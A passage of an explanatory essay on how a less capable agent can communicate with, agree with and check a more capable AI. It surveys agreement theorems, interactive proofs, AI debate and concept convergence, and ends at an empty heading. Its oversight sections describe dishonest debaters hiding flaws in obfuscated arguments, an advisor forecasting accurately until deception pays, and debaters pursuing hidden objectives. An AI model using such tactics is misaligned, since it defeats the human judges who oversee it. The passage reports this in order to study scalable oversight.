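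A short instruction leaves out information the listener may need if circumstances change. If the fisherman's engine fails at sea, "go out" doesn't tell him how long the calm will last. The one-bit message also works only if the office knows what he wants. If he hopes to photograph a storm and the office doesn't know, its message will leave out the distinctions he cares about.

### How far the theorem reaches

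Nixon's result requires the smaller agent's division to be a coarsening of the larger agent's, which excludes pairs like a dog and its owner. Xu finds that when a sender's and receiver's knowledge only partly overlaps, a mismatch in vocabulary can limit what they communicate even over a noiseless channel. But in Nixon's setting, a higher rate always helps, and a sender with enough bits can specify its class exactly.

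The sharper results, including the figures of 0.29 and 0.08, also assume that the smaller agent's actions don't affect what the larger one observes. This assumption fits weather forecasting better than joint physical tasks, such as two people carrying a sofa. Memory is the only kind of capacity in the model, and none of the eight test environments had more than 257 states.

So nobody can yet calculate a critical rate for a person and an AI model. The sampling needed to count an agent's classes exactly can grow exponentially with its memory. But the counting formula is logarithmic, so even if an AI model distinguished a billion times as many classes as a person, the formula would give only about 30 bits per step.

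Nixon also applies the theory to human feedback, where a person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. But that message goes from the smaller agent to the larger, and in this model the child knows nothing about the road that the driver doesn't already know. Feedback is valuable because the AI model learns from it what people want, which is separate from the state of the world.

Adding agents of intermediate ability doesn't reduce the number of bits either, so if chains of overseers are useful, it must be for some other reason. Nixon proves that the direct rate between two agents is never more than the sum of the rates along a chain between them, if each link also has to be more accurate than the whole. In the five-state environment, going from 781 classes to 774 and then to 289 takes 0.01 plus 1.42 bits, the same 1.43 as before.

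### Reaching agreement

The driver and the child never argue, but other pairs of agents can see the same things and still disagree about what is likely or what would be good. The amount they must communicate is then the length of the argument.

The classic result is a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It applies to two honest and perfectly rational agents who have a common prior, meaning that they would give every possibility the same probability before learning anything. If each one's estimate of something is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on, then their estimates must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other is relying on.

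Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long they would have to talk to get there. Two agents take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a flood. They will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. To come within 0.25 of each other with a probability of 75%, they need at most 64 messages. To come within 0.1 with a probability of 90%, they need at most 1,000.

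The bound doesn't depend on how much either agent knows. Each announcement that surprises the listener moves the listener's estimate by roughly ε or more, in a direction the speaker can't predict. The estimate therefore follows a random walk between 0 and 1, which reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps of size ε. The formal proof uses the average of the squared estimate, which rises by more than δε² with every message until the agents agree, and cannot exceed 1.

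Aaronson also shows that each announcement can be just "high", "medium" or "low", which takes two bits, but the guaranteed limit is then about 3,000 times larger.

If Aaronson's theorem applied to a person and a superintelligence, they could settle almost any single question in an afternoon. But the theorem assumes that both agents can conceive of every possible state of the world, and that each knows how the other's knowledge depends on that state. It is about agents with different evidence, whereas a smaller agent in our sense may be unable to conceive of some of the possibilities. The household of 1700, for example, has no prior about carbon monoxide to share.

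Perfectly rational agents also behave oddly. If Bob puts the chance of something at 5% and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since the shared prior may be wrong. Two agents who ignored all their evidence and always answered "one half" would agree without communicating.

### Without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior. N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, have to agree about M objectives, each of which depends on which of D states the world is in. Up to a constant factor, they can always manage it in

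MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The part with ε and δ is the cost of a conversation like Aaronson's among many agents. The part with D is the cost of arriving at a common prior in the first place.

D may be huge. A prior is a list of D probabilities, and agents who might differ about any of them more or less have to go through them all. For two agents and one objective, MN²D is 4D. If describing a situation takes 20 yes-or-no features, D is about a million and the agents may need about four million messages, a number that doubles with each extra feature.

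The agents may not need to communicate this much. Nayebi proves that, whatever method the agents use, some cases require at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits. This minimum grows with the number of objectives and agents but doesn't depend on D, the number of states. The proven minimum depends on D only for a narrower family of methods, in which the agents first construct a common prior and no single bit can change anyone's beliefs much. It is then about MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors initially were.

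The smaller agent could avoid most of the communication by adopting the larger agent's estimate. A fisherman who does this with the weather office agrees with it after one message. Nayebi's definition excludes this, because each agent has to reach the estimate from its own prior and what it has learned. People still often defer to a doctor or a mechanic this way, and whether that is wise depends on whether they have reason to believe the expert.

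Limits on computation greatly increase the time agents may need to agree. Nayebi considers agents that can evaluate an objective in a given state and draw samples from each other's beliefs, but can't calculate probabilities exactly. The time within which they are sure to agree grows exponentially with D. Even with a common prior, two agents and tolerances of one half, the bound on the number of these operations has about 19 trillion digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

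That figure is an upper limit for one procedure, not the amount of work that agreement alone requires. The procedure also requires the agents to be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. Two agents who both said "one half" would trivially meet the standard for agreement, so nearly all the work goes into imitating perfect rationality. Aaronson's earlier procedure for agents with limited computing power has a similar problem. Its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), though it doesn't depend on how much the agents know.

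Nayebi also gives a lower bound for agents that learn about each other by sampling, which is harder to dismiss. If two agents' beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of one in a billion, they need about a billion samples to notice. In Nayebi's worst case, the number of samples grows like e^D, which is about 5 × 10²¹ with only D = 50 states. Such a small difference hardly affects either agent's average estimate, so it matters mainly if the rare event happens. The bound also doesn't cover a speaker who can name the event, as the driver does by saying "ice".

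Nayebi concludes that people should try to agree with AI systems on a short list of objectives and concentrate on the situations where safety is most at stake. An objective can also be whether a given action is the best one, so the agents needn't agree on everything behind the choice.

### Two separate costs

Nixon's rate is the number of bits per step it takes to keep a listener informed about a changing situation. Nayebi's bounds apply to the total length of a conversation that ends when the agents agree. Either quantity can be large while the other is small. Two forecasters with the same instruments but very different hunches have no new observations to share, yet they may argue for years. The driver and the child may have no disagreement, but the driver still has to speak at every bend to keep the child informed.

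For the same reason, a larger world model doesn't by itself make communication hopeless. It makes messages longer only where the extra distinctions affect what the listener does, and that length grows with the logarithm of the number of classes. The amount of communication needed to reach agreement depends more on how many objectives are in dispute and how differently the two sides started out. People may find it easier to take useful directions from a superintelligence than to agree with it on what the directions should achieve.

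Neither measure includes learning the code. In the driving game, the child doesn't need the concept of ice, because one word can mean "brake gently" and another "turn round". But somebody has to teach the child those words before the first bend, whereas Nixon's agents know their code from the start.

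## Can the smaller agent check what it does not understand?

A fisherman who adopts the weather office's estimate avoids a long conversation, but he needs some reason to believe the office. He could learn meteorology and redo its work, but then he would lose the effort he saved by relying on it. Sometimes one agent can more easily test whether another is right, without understanding how it knows.

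*Interactive Proofs*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which Marla tells Arthur she can distinguish Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, he pours the drinks into two unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. She tastes both and names them. Someone guessing would be right half the time, and would be right 50 times in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts. So after 50 correct rounds, Arthur can be sure of Marla's ability even if the drinks taste the same to him.

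### Two graphs and a coin

Computer scientists call this kind of test an interactive proof. A weak verifier questions a strong prover it need not trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. An honest prover should nearly always be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however clever, should have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

The standard example uses graphs, which are dots joined by lines. Two graphs have the same shape if you can relabel the dots of one so that its lines match the other's. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines meeting at every dot, but no relabeling turns one into the other. This is easy to see with six dots, but with 50 dots there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ relabelings, far too many to try one by one. A prover could show that two graphs have the same shape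 by producing the relabeling that matches them, but there is no equally obvious way to show that no such relabeling exists.

The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of two graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it chose. If the graphs have different shapes, a prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they have the same shape, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A prover that falsely claims the shapes differ therefore passes all k rounds with probability 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

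The verifier only has to understand the claim, shuffle some labels and remember the result of the coin flip, and it may never learn how the graphs differ.

### What a weak verifier can check

This method covers a large range of claims. A task takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. The class IP contains every yes-or-no problem whose answer a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. The class PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a long board game. In 1992 the computer scientist Adi Shamir published a proof that the two classes are the same (IP = PSPACE).

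The main trick is to turn logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then x + y − xy equals 1 when x or y is true and 0 when neither is. Three of the four combinations of values make "x or y" true, but suppose a cheating prover says that all four do.

1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The honest answer is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two values of x, or 3 altogether. The cheat needs a total of 4 and sends 2x + 1.
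2. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 5. The cheat's formula gives 11, so the cheat must now defend 11 as the total when x is 5. The true total is 6.
3. The verifier asks for the formula in y when x is 5. The honest answer is 5 − 4y. The cheat needs a total of 11 and sends 5 + y.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say y = 3, for which the cheat's formula gives 8. The verifier works out x + y − xy for itself, gets −7, and rejects the claim.

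Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the cheat succeeds only if the random number falls where they cross. If the verifier picks from a thousand numbers each time, this happens at most about twice in a thousand attempts. The verifier could have counted four cases unaided, but with 300 variables there would be more cases than atoms in the observable universe, and the procedure would still take only 300 rounds. Shamir extended the method from counting to all of PSPACE.

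The theorem also sets a limit. A polynomial-time verifier can't check anything outside PSPACE this way, and making the prover stronger doesn't help.

### A stranger with no shared language

Arthur and Marla speak the same language, but in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) study two sides that must first find a common code. In their example, an extraterrestrial called Alice contacts a man called Bob, who does not understand her messages. Bob wants her help with a hard yes-or-no problem, such as whether his computer has a virus. Juba and Sudan call Alice helpful if somebody with limited computing power could get the right answers from her, whatever messages she has already received.

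Bob tries one interpreter after another, each a program that turns his questions into signals and Alice's signals into answers. With each one, he asks his question and demands an interactive proof of the answer. If the interpreter is wrong, he gets gibberish or an answer whose proof fails, and he moves on to the next. If Alice is helpful, one of them eventually works.

Bob therefore treats a misunderstanding as he would treat a lie, and he can solve the same range of problems as he could with an Alice who might lie. Juba and Sudan prove that he can succeed with every helpful Alice on any problem in PSPACE, but on none outside it. Outside PSPACE, whatever strategy Bob uses, some Alice who would help somebody else misleads him. His goal has to be checkable because the check is his only sign that he has found the right interpreter.

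Bob may still misunderstand Alice in ways that make no difference. If Alice used "left" for "right" and "clockwise" for "counterclockwise", the two might talk for years without noticing. Juba and Sudan count an exchange as successful if Bob can't distinguish it from a successful one. In *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2009), they argue more generally that agents can communicate without a common language if their goals are verifiable and compatible.

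The search for an interpreter can be slow because the number of possible interpreters doubles with each extra bit of length. If Alice ignores anyone who doesn't begin with a certain 40-bit password, Bob has about a trillion passwords to try. No general method does much better unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, respond by asking why Alice would have a password. If she wants to keep strangers out, she intends the delay. If she wants strangers to understand her, she will choose signals she expects them to try. Each side then has a list of likely ways to talk, with a probability for each. The overlap is found by taking the smaller of the two sides' probabilities for each way of talking and adding these up. If Alice expects half her callers to use English and half Spanish, while Bob tries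 English 10% of the time and Mandarin 90%, the overlap is 0.1. The time Bob needs grows only as a fixed power of one over the overlap, provided Alice is quick with the callers she expects. People and today's AI models start with a large overlap because the models learned from human text.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea as using one superhuman system to point out the flaws in another's work.

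*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One AI system writes the change, and a second, the critic, objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that calls on a library of ready-made code, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the documentation doesn't match the version in use. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

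The 2018 proposal included a theorem that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. The debate works like a board game in which one side looks for a move that wins against every reply, and the judge inspects only the final position. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for a computation built from s elementary operations, the judge needs to read only log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

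But perfect play requires unlimited computing power. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which they identified when people held practice debates. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into a long argument made of hard steps. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false, so a step must be wrong, but can't find it. If one step in 100 is wrong and the opponent picks one at random for the judge to check, the judge will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some of them are sound.

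*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes one solution, in which a debater writes out an argument in steps that a person could judge, and another debater looks for a wrong step. The honest debater can win with polynomial effort, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so a 1,000-page contract needs no more of them than a ten-page contract.

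This works only if such an argument exists and the debater can write it. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that this requirement excludes many tasks that an AI system could do efficiently but couldn't justify in a transcript of manageable length. Similarly, an experienced nurse may be right that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to explain why.

Prover-estimator debate again lets the debaters skip most of the argument. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover must choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw where neither side can find it, the estimator gives low probabilities to many of the claims, and the prover can't show that any of these probabilities is too low. The estimator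 doesn't need much more computing power than the prover.

This protocol requires the argument to be stable, meaning that its conclusion can't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A prover with a true but unstable argument loses. The original definition of stability contained an error that undermined the main theorem, and three of the paper's authors later found and corrected it. The estimator also never gives a counterargument, and the UK AI Security Institute lists restoring them as an open problem.

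*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates stability with an example. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it, and Alice lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of her list, don't belong on it. Her opponent Bob can check ten papers from the list at random and will find one that doesn't belong about 94% of the time. But if Alice lists 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper is enough to overturn the claim, and Bob has to check all 50. In the paper's new protocol, Bob wins if he can show that Alice's argument is this sensitive.

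Each paper's soundness may in turn depend on a vote among 99 smaller claims, and so on. With three such levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice always lists two thirds of the claims in each vote, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one each time he works down through the levels. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average.

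### Tests with real judges

All these theorems assume that the judge gets the last small step right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between people, and 74% after questioning a single human adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Dishonest advisers deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges did no better with AI debaters, which were bad at finding useful quotations, than with a single AI adviser.

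In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people and stronger debaters. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

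| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Groups of people, debate and then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people who heard a single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance, or nearly so. The rest are statistically significant. Debate clearly helped people, but a judge who is right 58% of the time is too unreliable for theorems that require the last step to be correct. Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. About a quarter of judges were at least 85% confident afterwards, and 75% of those were right.

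Discussion among human judges added nothing to what they had learned from the debate. Among AI judges, discussion could do harm. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

The weakest judges may do better when their advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest AI judge's score by 6.3% but lowered the scores of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, but it fits the results for Gemma, a very small model that may have been unable to follow an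 argument between two skilled opponents.

### When the judge is a black box

The main objection to using interactive proofs on AI systems is that these proofs need mathematically precise claims. In the example with x and y, the verifier had the formula x + y − xy, so it could finish by working out the value for x = 5 and y = 3, even though 5 is neither true nor false. Now suppose x and y stand for whether a contract includes each of two clauses, and the question is whether a sensible person would call the contract fair. She can judge the contract with or without either clause, but not one in which x is 5, because a clause is either included or not.

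Computer scientists call such a judge a black box, or oracle, because one can ask it questions but can't see how it reaches the answers. When a computation consults a black box, IP = PSPACE is no longer true in general. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single prover works for every such computation. If a result depends on a million human judgments all being right, the verifier has to check all million.

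Debate is one way the smaller agent might check what it does not understand. The 2018 theorem still holds, because the debaters only need the judge to answer an ordinary question. But the debaters must be about equally able, one of them must be truthful, and they must have a reason to oppose each other. Two copies of the same model are equally able but may make the same mistakes.

Chen, Kalai and Xi offer another reply, which needs only one prover. They assume that the result would stay the same if a small share of the human judgments were wrong. If it can survive errors in 1% of them, a liar has to falsify more than 1% to change the result. Checking 300 judgments at random would then catch at least one false one about 95% of the time, whether there were ten thousand judgments or ten million. The prover has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so that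 it can't change them in response.

Requiring robustness is reasonable, since people make mistakes anyway. The requirement resembles the stability condition in debate and excludes the same delicate arguments. Excluding them may be unavoidable. Li and colleagues prove that no debate protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better than theirs, so further progress will require assumptions about how people judge.

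People also make mistakes when they check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who questions one AI model and rejects its claim as soon as a check fails. A conference organizer might test the claim that a schedule has no conflicts by looking up randomly chosen speakers and rooms. Each further check catches more false claims but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. In the earlier example of Alice's list of papers, suppose Bob wrongly faults a sound paper one time in 20. After ten checks, he accepts a false claim about 3% of the time, but a true one only 60% of the time. Smaller checks help if they are easy enough that people rarely make such mistakes.

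Random errors are easier to deal with than errors that everyone shares. In the formal theory of debate, human judgment defines the correct answer, so if people consistently judge a certain kind of unfair contract to be fair, the honest debater has to call it fair too.

### What a smaller agent can safely accept

A smaller agent can check a larger one most reliably when it can recognize a right answer that it couldn't have found. Someone who can't factor 8,051 can still check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Similarly, a person can accept a theorem if a computer program has checked an AI model's proof line by line and she understands what the theorem states. Like Arthur, she can also test a claim of ability by asking questions whose answers she already knows.

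Claims that depend on many human judgments are harder to check, but the smaller agent can accept some of them if a lie would require falsifying a good share of those judgments, or if an equally able opponent would gain by exposing it. This approach works much better for a review of 200 medical trials than for a criminal case that depends on one witness.

Forecasts are even harder to check. The fisherman can compare each morning's forecast with the day's weather, and after a year he will know how accurate the office has been. But an office that wanted to deceive him could forecast accurately until a day when the deception mattered. In the test with the graphs, the verifier checks the claim itself before accepting it. We have no such check today for the claim that a policy will benefit people in 50 years.

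Checking a claim also doesn't reveal why the prover made it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can argue honestly and still pursue hidden objectives, or include information in the transcript that they shouldn't disclose.

Some claims use concepts that the smaller agent lacks. The household of 1700 couldn't check an explanation of the bell that warns of carbon monoxide, but they could test the bell. They could put caged birds in several closed rooms and see whether the birds die only where the bell rings. If this held for a few dozen trials, they would have good reason to open the windows whenever the bell rang.

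## Are there concepts the smaller agent could never share?

A household in 1700 could rely on a bell that warned of carbon monoxide without having heard of the gas. A patient visitor could probably have taught them about it too, since chemists identified it within about a century, but no visitor could teach an ant. People might be able to learn a superintelligence's concepts with teaching, as the household could, or they might be unable to, like the ant.

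How likely two very different minds are to share concepts depends partly on where concepts come from. Minds that face the same world and the same constraints may arrive at much the same ideas. But if concepts mostly reflect the body, brain and history of whoever holds them, a very different mind might share few of ours.

### Why very different minds might share ideas

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that we could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because they would think much as we do. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs some notion of a thing, to keep track of what fills space, and of a goal, to decide how to use its time. Without the notion of a thing, it couldn't learn from experience. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion combinations of them, so a mind that stored scenes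 whole would never see the same one twice.

Minsky also thought that some ideas have no simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest possible computing machines and looked at what the first few thousand did. Most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer, which is a form of counting. A search that starts with simple processes, as Minsky thought evolution must, should therefore find counting long before it finds anything similar but different.

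It is also hard to change only a small part of arithmetic. If you try to leave out the number 4, then 2 + 2 has to be something else, say 5. Then 5 is even, and so are 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent again, you have only renamed the numbers.

Minsky called his arguments very weak, and studying a few thousand tiny machines can't show whether aliens would have a concept of marriage. He accepted that the principle must fail at some point, because complicated things have many variations. Beings far beyond us might have concerns we couldn't follow. He still expected humans and aliens to share enough concepts to discuss trade, including utility and ways of accounting for space and time.

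### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a precise condition under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. It represents concepts as latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes, such as the temperature of a gas.

Suppose a factory makes fair dice and loaded dice, and the loaded ones land on six half the time. You roll one die 1,000 times. Call the list of the first 500 results X₁, the list of the last 500 X₂, and the kind of die Λ. The variable Λ meets two conditions.

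The first is mediation. Once you know the kind of die, neither list tells you anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. You can work out the kind of die from either list alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A fair die gives about 83 sixes in 500 rolls and a loaded one about 250, so either list is enough to tell, almost certainly, whether the die is loaded. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets both conditions.

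Now suppose Alice thinks in terms of kinds of die, while Bob makes the same predictions about the rolls using some other variable. If his variable also satisfies mediation, it must determine the kind of die, because it must account for everything the two lists have in common, and either list reveals the kind of die. If Bob's variable is natural too, each variable determines the other, so translation works in both directions.

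No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob might use the whole first list as his variable, or the whole second list, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. So if Alice can recover a concept from Bob's variable no matter which one he chose, she must be able to recover it from each list alone.

If a human concept is natural, any AI system that meets the theorem's assumptions has the information to work it out, however strange the system's own variables are. For a person to have the information to work out an AI system's concept, that concept has to be natural, and the person's own model also has to make the same predictions as the system's and account for the link between the observations.

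The household could share one concept with the visitor, the presence of carbon monoxide, without knowing any chemistry. Suppose the gas always kills a caged bird and always sets off the bell, and nothing else kills the bird or sets off the bell. "Gas present" is then a natural latent for the bird and the bell. Once the household can predict how the two go together, they can always work out whether the gas is there from any variable they use to explain the link, even if they call it "bad air".

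The theorem applies only when both agents make the same predictions about some pair of observations, which a smaller agent often can't do. Many pairs also have no natural latent. For example, a father's height and his son's are related, but you can't identify from either height alone a single factor that fully explains the connection.

In most useful cases, the conditions hold only approximately. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once Bob's is known is then at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen one batch is uncertain about the majority result of the other by 0.058 bits on average. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias is therefore uncertain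 about the majority result by at most about 0.12 bits.

A translation can also exist but take too long to compute. Suppose someone encrypts the same message twice, with different random padding each time. The message is a perfect natural latent, because each encrypted version determines it and the two versions have nothing else in common. But a spy who has both versions and no key might need longer than the age of the universe to read it. Wentworth and Lorell add that two agents who share a natural latent still have to work out which words refer to it.

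### Do AI models arrive at the same concepts?

Researchers can test whether separately trained AI models end up with similar concepts. A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map where similar things are close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models improve, their maps are converging on a single statistical model of reality.

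Huh and colleagues gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each item, they found the ten nearest others in each model's representation and counted how many the two models had in common. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, that bigger models are more likely to find the best one, and that training favors simple solutions.

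The agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbors in ten, although chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Later studies have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that bigger models can look more alike by chance, partly because they have more layers from which to pick the best match. They measured this chance similarity by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the whole map, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbors. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that models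 also increasingly agree on which items link up across the whole map, but much less on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbor test with far more pictures. One vision model and one language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to choose from, but 0.008 with 15 million. If a small collection contains only one other car, both models may pick it as a car's nearest neighbor. In a huge collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both models divide cars into smaller groups, but merging either model's groups wouldn't produce the other's.

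*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies disagree because their tests differ in strictness. The nearest ten items out of 15 million are much closer together than the nearest ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall comes from a harder test. The paper also shows that part of Gröger and colleagues' result can come from how they corrected for picking the best layers. It concludes that whether the whole map converges remains an open question.

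Even genuine similarity between models may have causes other than a shared reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models with random settings, and 0.612 between trained ones. A common design can therefore produce a high score before the models have learned anything. The trained models agreed more on how to represent their inputs than on how to reason about them. Huh and colleagues themselves note that developers often want AI to resemble people, which could make models converge on human-like concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

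These experiments are better evidence for shared broad categories than for shared fine distinctions. They also mostly compare AI models with one another, so they don't show whether people could understand much larger models. Huh and colleagues suggest that how closely a poorer representation can match a richer one is limited by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. If so, the largest models could all agree with one another and still have concepts that people couldn't share.

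### Arguments about limits in principle

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that any kind of mind has certain ways of forming concepts, which may not let it grasp every property. He called a mind cognitively closed to the properties it can't grasp. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if people could grasp everything. McGinn's candidate for a property that people can't grasp was whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We know consciousness by introspection and the brain through our senses, and he thought neither could give us a concept that connects the two.

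In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that any other mind could, so he thinks the comparison with monkeys is misleading. Early calculating machines could each do only a few jobs, but beyond a certain threshold, a computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people have crossed a similar threshold for explanations. If he is right, a superintelligence's only advantages would be speed and memory, and people can add to their own with computers.

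Running a program isn't the same as understanding it, though. A clerk with enough paper could work through a chess program by hand and beat a grandmaster without learning why any move was good. Deutsch could reply that the clerk hasn't yet looked for the explanation, and grandmasters have learned some new ideas from a chess program. But that reply works only if there is an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind.

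Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a wholly untranslatable concept makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked what reason we could have to call a creature's noises a language if we could translate none of them. He argued that to interpret a speaker, we have to assume she is right about most ordinary things and work out what her words must then mean. We can make sense of particular differences in concepts only because we share so much else.

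The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could use Davidson's argument to conclude that nobody has concepts beyond theirs, and they would be wrong, because other people understand Gödel's theorem. So Davidson's argument works better against the claim that two agents could share no concepts than against the claim that they could share only some. A superintelligence that discussed prices and the weather with us would share many concepts with us, but it could still have others we couldn't learn.

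Any concepts the smaller agent could never share are probably not about everyday objects. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that even a very advanced system may find no better way to identify dogs than by the features people use. It predicts unfamiliar concepts in physics and mathematics, where people have often replaced their own concepts. For example, the ancient Greeks had roughly our idea of a dog but a different idea of matter. This is compatible with Minsky's view of arithmetic, since counting may have no simple alternatives even if more advanced mathematics has many.

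### Never, or not in a lifetime

Deutsch's argument allows for concepts that a person could learn in principle but not within her lifetime. Someone who studies eight hours a day for 50 years studies for 146,000 hours. If a concept took a million hours to learn, she would need almost seven times that long, even if she could understand every step.

Leaving notes for a successor wouldn't help the smaller agent much, because the successor would first have to learn everything in them. A better explanation might help, as it did with calculus, which took some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century to invent and which teenagers now learn at school. A group can also divide up the work, as the designers of an airliner do, although then perhaps nobody understands the whole.

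If an agent has a deadline, a concept that takes too long to learn is as useless to it as one it could never learn. But longer lives, better teaching or more computing power could help only with concepts that are slow to learn. Nobody has shown that any particular concept is permanently beyond people, but this is weak evidence that no such concepts exist, because we would have trouble recognizing one.

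AI could make the problem of time worse. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) point out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that training a network to make good predictions may be an easier way to acquire some knowledge than science. For example, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold may be much easier to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. People could then have accurate predictions for decades before anyone could explain them.

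### The diamond in the vault

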